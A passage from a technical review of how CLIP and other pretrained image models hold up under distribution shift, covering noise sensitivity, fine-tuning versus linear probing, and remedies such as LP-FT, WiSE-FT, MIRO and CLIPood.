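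Their main measure is the change in a model's rank among all 1,174, which exaggerates the difference between CLIP and label-trained models. One CLIP model fell from 85.9% to 70.8% accuracy and dropped 74 places. A label-trained model of the same size lost more accuracy, falling from 79.2% to 62.2%, but rose 375 places because it had started near the bottom. Measured by accuracy, four CLIP models lost 15 to 18 points and four label-trained models lost 11 to 21.

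Kim and colleagues found a clearer difference when they fine-tuned the models on photographs of pets and then added noise. They trace much of it to a preprocessing step that subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another before the picture enters the network. With pixel values between 0 and 1, CLIP models divide by about 0.26 to 0.28, while many label-trained transformers use the "Inception constants" and divide by 0.5. Dividing by the smaller number makes the noise almost twice as large when it reaches the network.

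If $L$ limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three divisors, then noise $\eta$ can change the output $F(x)$ by at most

$$\|F(x+\eta)-F(x)\| \le \frac{L}{\sigma_{\min}}\,\|\eta\|$$

For the same $L$, this limit is 1.91 times higher with CLIP's constants. Kim and colleagues tested the explanation by fine-tuning each model with both sets of constants. The table gives accuracy in percent on noisy pictures of pets.

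| Pretraining of a ViT-B/16 | With CLIP's constants | With the Inception constants |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 70.2 | 77.3 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 54.0 | 75.6 |
| CLIP, DataComp | 67.3 | 78.4 |
| Masked autoencoder (no labels or captions) | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Labels, ImageNet | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21k (a larger version) | 91.9 | 92.6 |

Changing the constants raised the accuracy of these CLIP models by 7 to 22 points. But the constants can't be the whole explanation, because giving the label-trained models CLIP's constants lowered their accuracy by only about a point, and the CLIP models remained at least 10 points behind the label-trained models after the change. Dividing by a smaller number also enlarges the picture and the noise equally, and a network could compensate with smaller weights in its first layer. The formula gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, which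 is a poor guide to how sensitive a particular network is.

The masked autoencoder, which was trained to fill in hidden patches of images, was about as vulnerable as the CLIP models, so this weakness does not require training on captions. The backbones trained on labels may have been more resistant because of the labels themselves, or because their training recipes often include heavy distortion of the images.

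Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on a wider mixture of changes, including noise, blur, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and renditions. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify a picture it had previously got right. This failure rate followed

$$\text{failure rate} \approx 55.5 - 3.16\,\log_{10} n$$

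in percent, for a model trained on $n$ pictures. The formula gives about 36% for a training set the size of ImageNet and 28% for 400 million pictures. Most CLIP models did worse than their amount of data would predict, while the largest DINOv2 model, trained without captions on a smaller but carefully selected set, had the lowest failure rate at 10.3%. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect the quality of CLIP's web data. But they tested CLIP zero-shot, whereas the DINOv2 classifier had learned from ImageNet labels, so the last layer may account for some of the difference. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the formula overstates what data alone contributes.

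### Mild shifts that are rare in pretraining

Pretrained models can do worse than networks trained from scratch. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on clean handwritten digits with frozen, pretrained ResNet-50 backbones, each with a linear probe trained on clean digits. They then tested the models on digits with ten increasing levels of noise. All the models were equally accurate on clean digits. At the lowest noise level, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the pixel range, CLIP fell more than 40 points behind the network trained from scratch. The gap kept growing until the noise was moderate. A Vision Transformer showed a similar but milder pattern.

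Li and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is very rare in CLIP's training data. Rotation is more common, and the results for it were different. The pretrained models were only slightly worse than the networks trained from scratch under small and moderate rotations, and much better under large ones.

Backbones pretrained on ImageNet also failed on the noisy digits, so this weakness isn't specific to CLIP. Adding slightly noisy digits to the training data sometimes improved the pretrained models a great deal, which suggests that they already had useful features but that training on clean digits alone didn't lead the linear probe to rely on them. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because all layers of the network trained from scratch could adapt to digits, while the pretrained backbones were frozen.

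On images from 15 ImageNet bird classes, the ImageNet backbones were more robust than CLIP to noise and low resolution. This is less surprising, since those backbones had been pretrained on ImageNet.

These results show that pretraining does not always help with extrapolation. In the logistic regression example, it helped only because the pretrained weight for drawings happened to be positive. Pretraining that provides no information about noisy digits, or misleading information, can fail to improve a model or make it worse. As an example of harm, Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls, an ImageNet class but not a CIFAR-10 class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 mostly ignored them.

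### Satellite, medical and microscope images

Specialised image datasets often involve both extrapolation and biased training data. In the WILDS satellite data, models must extrapolate because the test images are from later years than the training images, and the training data is biased because it covers some regions more than others.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 on these pictures to help with the later years, and retrained the last layer on data balanced by region to reduce the bias. Each step gave some effective robustness over networks trained from scratch, and the two together gave the most. Pretraining and the new last layer mostly corrected errors on different pictures, which supports the idea that they address different failures. However, the data for the new layer came from a validation set outside the original training distribution, so this step may have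 helped with extrapolation too.

Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet pretraining gave no such benefit on satellite images. The results could differ because CLIP's pretraining data is more varied, or because Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst region.

Pretraining on everyday photographs can help a lot with medical images. On the Camelyon17 slides, the frozen BYOL backbone made about a quarter as many errors at the new hospital as a network trained from scratch.

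General-purpose models almost always failed on the microscope images used to test MicroCLIP. Training on cell images helped greatly, but even MicroCLIP was only half as accurate on unfamiliar cell lines as on new combinations of familiar structures and cell lines.

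## What fine-tuning does to pretrained features

The fourth premise in the argument for pretraining is that CLIP's features survive adaptation to a particular task. Shortcuts in the task data threaten this, but fine-tuning can damage the features even without shortcuts, because it changes the backbone to suit the training images, and those changes may not suit other images.

### Fine-tuning compared with linear probing

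On test pictures that resemble the training pictures, full fine-tuning usually beats a linear probe. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether this also holds under distribution shift. They started from backbones pretrained with CLIP or with MoCo, which, like SimCLR, learns from unlabelled pictures. They trained on six datasets, chose all settings by accuracy on unshifted data, and tested on ten shifted sets. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these. Its last column is for a remedy described below, which trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes.

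| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, average of six | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted data, average of ten | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (replication of CIFAR-10) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| STL (other photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Animal classes with new subtypes, such as polar bears for "bear" | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
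| Satellite images from other continents | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| DomainNet, trained on sketches, tested on other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |

Compared with a linear probe, fine-tuning gained 2 points on familiar data and lost 7 on shifted data. The probe did better on eight of the ten shifted sets, all except CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were attempts to replicate the original data. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the probe scored 70.6% and the fine-tuned model 52.4%.

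Without DomainNet, the average gap on shifted data shrinks from 7 points to 5. DomainNet was also the only dataset on which fine-tuning did worse on familiar pictures (84.5% against 89.4%). Its training set had only about 20,000 pictures, so some of fine-tuning's shortfall there may be ordinary overfitting.

### How features become distorted

A model with two inputs illustrates Kumar and colleagues' explanation. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The backbone computes a single feature, $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$, and the last layer multiplies it by a number $v$. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, but the last layer is new and starts at $v = 0$. In the training data, $x_1$ varies but $x_2$ is always zero. For example, $x_2$ could represent something that appears only in drawings, when all the training images are photographs.

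A linear probe changes only $v$. It reaches $v = 1$, which fits the training data and also gives the right output for any $x_2$.

Fine-tuning changes the backbone too. If $x_1$ has an average square of 1, the training loss is $(v b_1 - 1)^2$, and in the limit of small steps the weights follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2\,(v b_1 - 1)\, b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2\,(v b_1 - 1)\, v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

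Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same right-hand side, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ never changes. It starts at $-1$. Training stops when $v b_1 = 1$, and the two conditions together give

$$v^4 + v^2 - 1 = 0, \qquad v \approx 0.786, \qquad b_1 \approx 1.272$$

The model now fits the training data perfectly, as the probe did. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the output gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.786, which is 21% too low. The last layer's weight stopped growing before it reached 1 because $b_1$ grew too, and training did not increase $b_2$ to compensate.

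Weights like $b_2$ also stayed fixed in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis, which preserved what the model had learned about drawings in pretraining. Here, however, the unchanged part of the backbone feeds into a last layer that was fitted to the changed part.

Stopping early does not help in this model, because the weight on $x_2$ equals $v$, which climbs from 0 to 0.786 and is closest to 1 at the end of training. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general result for networks with two linear layers. If the pretrained features are perfect, a linear probe has no error on shifted data, while fine-tuning from a random last layer has some error throughout training. They also tested real networks, choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted test data itself, which an engineer could not do. Average accuracy for fine-tuning rose to 61.3%, still well below the 67.1% for linear probing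 under the same selection.

Direct evidence that real features distort in this way is weaker. On the animal classes, fine-tuning moved the feature vectors of familiar pictures by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. The familiar features moved more, as predicted, and the difference exceeds the measurement error, but in the simple model the shifted feature did not move at all.

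Linear probing also needs good pretrained features to beat fine-tuning under shift. Suppose pretraining had left $b_1$ at 0.8. A linear probe would then need $v = 1.25$ to fit the training data, which would give $x_2$ 25% too much weight. Fine-tuning with $v$ starting at zero would end at $v \approx 0.85$ and give $x_2$ 15% too little. In a test with an older MoCo backbone that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the shifted animal pictures, at 71% against 66%.

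### Starting from a better last layer

If the damage comes from a last layer that starts with the wrong weights, training that layer first should reduce it. LP-FT does this by training a linear probe and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the two-input model, the second stage starts at $v = 1$ with no error, so the gradient is zero and the features don't change. On the animal pictures, LP-FT moved the feature vectors about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did, and it had the best average on both familiar and shifted data (see the table above).

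The proof covers only perfect features, and the benefit can disappear with a weaker backbone. In *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022) applied LP-FT to an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the domain generalisation benchmark DomainBed. LP-FT averaged 63.3% accuracy, slightly below the 64.2% of ordinary fine-tuning.

CLIP's last layer can be built from the class names, so fine-tuning can start without first training a probe. Fine-tuning from this layer can still reduce accuracy under distribution shift. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet this way. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

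Training only the last layer on ImageNet lowered the average over the shifted sets by much less, to 72.6%. So in this model, replacing the text-based classifier lowered the average by about one point, and fine-tuning the backbone as well lowered it by about four more. OpenAI found that such a layer removes most of CLIP's effective robustness. The two results are compatible because effective robustness also takes into account the 9-point gain on ImageNet.

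### Averaging two sets of weights

Wortsman and colleagues' own remedy is WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It takes the weights $\theta_0$ of the zero-shot model and the weights $\theta_1$ of the same model after fine-tuning, and averages them number by number:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing constant $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and the recommended value is 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Mixing produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original. The table gives accuracy in percent.

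| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Fine-tuned | Average of the two, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |

The averaged model beat both of its parents on every test set, including ImageNet itself. (The zero-shot score on ObjectNet is lower than OpenAI's figure partly because it uses ImageNet's names for the classes.)

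One would expect averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights to give a compromise between the two models rather than an improvement on both. In the two-input model, suppose pretraining gave $b_1 = 0.8$ and $b_2 = 1$, and the text-based layer starts at $v = 1$. The zero-shot model is exact on $x_2$ but 20% too low on $x_1$. Fine-tuning makes it exact on $x_1$ but 9% too high on $x_2$. The averaged model has errors of 10% on $x_1$ and 5% on $x_2$, so on each input it is worse than the better of the two models.

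Wortsman and colleagues can explain the extra gain from averaging weights when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The models make different mistakes, and each tends to be more confident where it is more accurate. When they disagree, the average therefore usually follows the zero-shot model on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet pictures. Wortsman and colleagues have no full explanation for the gain when fine-tuning changes the whole network. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts gives accuracy no better than chance. Averaging a pretrained network with its fine-tuned version presumably works because their weights are still close enough that the loss stays low all along the line between them.

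WiSE-FT also removes a difficult choice of learning rate. When the team fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two rates, one ten times the other, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 on the shifted sets. They could not have identified the better rate from ImageNet scores alone. With weight averaging, the more damaging rate no longer forced a trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets.

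Averaging does not seem to require a strong zero-shot model. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on the camera-trap and satellite datasets from WILDS, but averaging still improved the fine-tuned model's performance under shift by 6.2 and 3.5 points, respectively.

Weight averaging has since been used beyond image models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied it to language models fine-tuned on mathematical problems, aiming to combine the variety of answers a model produces early in fine-tuning with the higher single-attempt accuracy it reaches later. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher accuracy with less data.

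### Keeping fine-tuning close to the pretrained model

A different approach acts during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. Cha and colleagues imagine an oracle, a model whose features work in every possible domain, and argue that fine-tuning should preserve as much information about the oracle's features as it can. No such model exists, so they substitute the pretrained backbone. Their method, MIRO, adds a penalty for each feature at several depths of the network:

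$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma_k^2 + \frac{(z^0_k - z_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}\right]$$

Here $z^0_k$ is the value of feature $k$ in the pretrained network, $z_k$ is its value in the network being trained, and the variance $\sigma_k^2$ is a number that training adjusts. For a given amount of change in a feature, the cheapest variance equals the average squared change, and the penalty for the feature then comes to

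$$1 + \ln \mathbb{E}\left[(z^0_k - z_k)^2\right]$$

Doubling a feature's change therefore always adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the penalty, whatever the size of the change. A plain squared penalty would grow far more when a large change doubled than when a small one did. MIRO thus keeps most features nearly unchanged while letting a few change a lot if the task requires it. In practice, the learned variances were small in the early layers and grew towards the output.

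CLIPood, by Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPood*, keeps the text encoder frozen and classifies by similarity to the class names throughout fine-tuning. It adds two things. The first is a margin in the loss. Write $S(I,T_c)$ for the similarity between a picture and the text for class $c$, and $D(T_y,T_c)$ for one minus the similarity between the texts for the correct class $y$ and class $c$. The loss is

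$$-\ln \frac{e^{S(I,T_y)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\left(S(I,T_c) + \lambda D(T_y,T_c)\right)/\tau}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.01$. As an invented example, let a picture of a cow have similarities of 0.30 to "cow", 0.25 to "camel" and 0.15 to "teapot", and let the text distances from "cow" be 0.2 for "camel" and 0.5 for "teapot". Without the margin, the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.99 and there is little left to learn. The margin raises the two wrong scores to 0.31 and 0.30, and the probability falls to 0.21, so training continues to separate them. It demands a wider separation from the teapot than from the camel, which keeps some of the order among the classes that the text encoder learned in pretraining.

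CLIPood's second addition is another kind of weight averaging. It averages the model's weights from every step of fine-tuning, but steps near the beginning and end count most. The first and last tenths of the steps each make up about 20% of the average. On DomainNet, this scored 63.5%, against 62.7% when Shu and colleagues used WiSE-FT instead.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five DomainBed datasets. SWAG is a model trained to predict the hashtags of 3.6 billion Instagram pictures.

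| Backbone | Study | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | Cha and colleagues | 64.2 | 65.9 (MIRO) |
| ResNet, CLIP | Cha and colleagues | 44.9 | 61.2 (MIRO) |
| ViT-B, CLIP | Cha and colleagues | 61.1 | 73.7 (MIRO) |
| RegNet, SWAG | Cha and colleagues | 68.0 | 74.1 (MIRO) |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | Shu and colleagues | 76.7 | 78.6 (CLIPood) |

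In Cha and colleagues' experiments, a CLIP transformer did worse after ordinary fine-tuning than a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Shu and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning on a similar CLIP model, with a very low learning rate and a last layer initialised from the text vectors. Their model reached 76.7%, almost 16 points more than Cha and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP model and also more than MIRO. Zero-shot CLIP scores 70.2% on the same datasets, so ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy in the first case and raised it in the second.

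Much of MIRO's 12.6-point gain may therefore come from repairing damage that gentler fine-tuning would have avoided. CLIPood's 1.9-point gain over a well-tuned baseline is probably a better guide to how much a special method adds.

Cha and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, which sets how strongly MIRO preserves the pretrained features. Increasing $\lambda$ improved accuracy in unseen domains for CLIP and SWAG, but reduced it for the ImageNet backbone, most clearly on cartoons and sketches. They suspect this is because ImageNet contains hardly any such pictures, which would leave little worth preserving.

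CLIPood can also keep CLIP's ability to recognise classes that are absent from the task data. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned on half the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested on both halves. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 83.9% on the trained classes and stayed at about 74% on the untrained ones. CoOp, an earlier method that learns the wording of the prompt from the task data, reduced accuracy on the untrained classes by 11 points.

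### Pictures that the pretrained model already understands

High scores on DomainBed after fine-tuning might come from what a method learns or from CLIP's pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. Before any fine-tuning, they computed an alignment score for each test picture, the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the text vector of its correct class. Their alignment hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model will do well on pictures with high alignment scores and badly on those with low ones.

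The alignment score strongly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning, which ranged from almost zero at low scores to almost perfect at high ones. A simpler measure, similarity to the closest picture in the pretraining data (LAION-400M), predicted accuracy only weakly.

They then discarded the DomainBed images that scored below 0.15, because these were often mislabelled, and the few above 0.40, because these tended to contain the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21 into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. All the models in the table started from the same CLIP backbone that produced the scores. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five datasets and then for the camera-trap dataset TerraIncognita alone.

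| Model | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | TerraIncognita, well aligned | TerraIncognita, poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| LP-FT | 72.0 | 47.7 | 40.9 | 23.1 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 18.5 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 63.5 | 19.9 |
| Trained on the target domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.4 | 83.2 |

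Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalise. CLIPood scores within about 6 points of the model trained on target data for well-aligned images, but almost 19 points below it for the rest.

However, part of the gap between the columns comes from how the pictures were scored. Zero-shot CLIP classifies by this same similarity, so it tends to get low-scoring pictures wrong, and every other model in the table started as the same network. The poorly aligned pictures are also harder for reasons unrelated to pretraining. In most of the datasets, the labelled object tends to be smaller in them, and even models trained on the target domain are 15 points less accurate on them.

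It is fairer to measure how much fine-tuning adds in each group, and those results are less discouraging. CLIPood improves on the zero-shot model by 6 points for well-aligned pictures and 9 for poorly aligned ones. Without TerraIncognita, the improvements are about half a point and 7 points, so nearly all of CLIPood's gain on the other four datasets is on poorly aligned pictures. On the poorly aligned pictures of Office-Home, it scores 63.9%, compared with 61.9% for the model trained on the target domain. The well-aligned pictures of PACS and VLCS leave little room for improvement, and zero-shot CLIP scores higher on them than any of the single methods does after fine-tuning.

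The main failure is on TerraIncognita, where zero-shot CLIP recognises 33.2% of the animals across all pictures, CLIPood recognises 58.5%, and a model also trained on the test location recognises 92.4%. The poorly aligned and well-aligned groups contain different mixtures of species, so the difference between them partly reflects which animals CLIP knows. But even for well-aligned pictures, training on the test location adds 30 percentage points, which suggests that something about each camera's pictures is hard to learn from other cameras.

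The same dataset also shows that staying close to the pretrained model is not always best. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning scored 60.9% on it and CLIPood 60.4%, both far above the zero-shot score. When the pretrained model performs poorly on a dataset, it has fewer useful features for fine-tuning to damage.

### Conflicting results on street scenes

Two studies of semantic segmentation reached opposite conclusions about whether CLIP is a good starting point for fine-tuning. Segmentation assigns a class such as "road" or "bicycle" to every pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the true label overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged. Both studies trained on street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested on real ones, and one also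 tested on a second synthetic dataset.

In *A Simple Recipe for Language-guided Domain Generalized Segmentation*, Fahes, Vu and colleagues (2023) found CLIP pretraining much worse than ImageNet pretraining, although both models did equally well on images from the game. In *Strong but simple*, Hümmer, Schwonberg and colleagues (2023) set out to challenge that result and found CLIP better. The scores below are mIoU in percent and are not comparable between columns, because the networks and test sets differ.

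| | Fahes and colleagues | Hümmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | ResNet-50 | ViT-L (304 million parameters) |
| Optimiser and backbone learning rate | SGD, 0.01 | AdamW, 0.00001 |
| Training steps | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| ImageNet pretraining, fine-tuned | 25.9 | 48.0 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 14.7 | 54.9 |
| CLIP, backbone frozen | 30.0 | 51.2 |

SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches, while AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, so their learning rates can't be compared directly. But the second recipe looks gentler, and Hümmer and colleagues kept training short to avoid fitting the game's graphics too closely. Fahes and colleagues' own results show that the recipe matters. With AdamW, the fine-tuned CLIP model rose from 14.7 to about 22 or 23, depending on the settings, while the ImageNet model only rose to about 27, so CLIP's deficit shrank by more than half.

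The type of network may account for some of the rest. The CLIP ResNet was also the most fragile backbone in Cha and colleagues' experiments, scoring 44.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, when Hümmer and colleagues fine-tuned a larger CLIP ResNet to detect objects in street scenes, it averaged 36.9% in unfamiliar weather and lighting, compared with 33.5% for the best method that started from ImageNet pretraining.

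The LP-FT remedy did not carry over to Fahes and colleagues' set-up, where training the new segmentation layers first and then fine-tuning everything scored 21.1, well below the 30.0 from leaving the backbone frozen. Fine-tuning only the last few layers of the backbone scored 32.4, and mixing in artificial styles, which CLIP's text encoder helped to generate from short descriptions, raised this to 38.9. Hümmer and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning the whole transformer worked best, and that freezing its early layers did more harm than freezing its late ones.

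The advantage of captions in the second study is also smaller than it looks in the table. Ordinary training on the ImageNet-21k labels scored 48.0, but DeiT3, a stronger training recipe on the same images, reached 53.7, only 1.2 points below CLIP. EVA-02-CLIP, a newer caption-trained model, reached 63.1, but it differs from CLIP in its architecture, its use of about 2 billion images, and an earlier training stage in which parts of the images were hidden. Hümmer and colleagues do not determine which of these differences raised the score.

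### Adapting to the test pictures

Recent work also adapts CLIP while it is in use, without labels. A common method, entropy minimisation, changes a few weights so that predictions on the incoming images become more certain. It lowers the entropy of a prediction $p$ over the classes, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. This is risky if the model is confidently wrong, because the update then makes it still more confident.

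Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, report that this happens with CLIP on the blurred and noisy photographs of ImageNet-C. After entropy minimisation, CLIP was more than 95% confident in many of its wrong answers, and its average accuracy on the most heavily damaged images was 25.2%. The method had changed only some scaling constants in the network, so even a small update can be harmful.

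Their remedy adds a frozen DINOv2 backbone, whose training used no text. For a batch of $B$ pictures, let $C$ hold the CLIP vectors and $D$ the DINOv2 vectors, one picture per row. The matrix $C^\top D / B$ records which CLIP features tend to occur with which DINOv2 features. It can translate the class names' text vectors into DINOv2's feature space, so that DINOv2 can classify pictures too. The method averages the two models' scores and trains on

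$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) \;-\; H\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i\right)$$

with the least confident pictures left out of the first sum. The second term rewards variety across the batch. With two classes, a model that confidently calls every picture a cow gets a loss of 0, while one that confidently calls half of them camels gets $-0.69$. A final step corrects for classes that the model predicts too often.

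On ImageNet-C, the full method was 4.8 points more accurate than the best earlier method of this kind that uses CLIP. Kim, Hwang and Cho blame the original failure on CLIP's training with text, which they think pulls corrupted images towards the wrong class name. Their measurements only partly support this. With entropy minimisation, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400. Adding only a second backbone, DINOv2, reduced it to 0.210, but changing only the training objective reduced it to 0.101.
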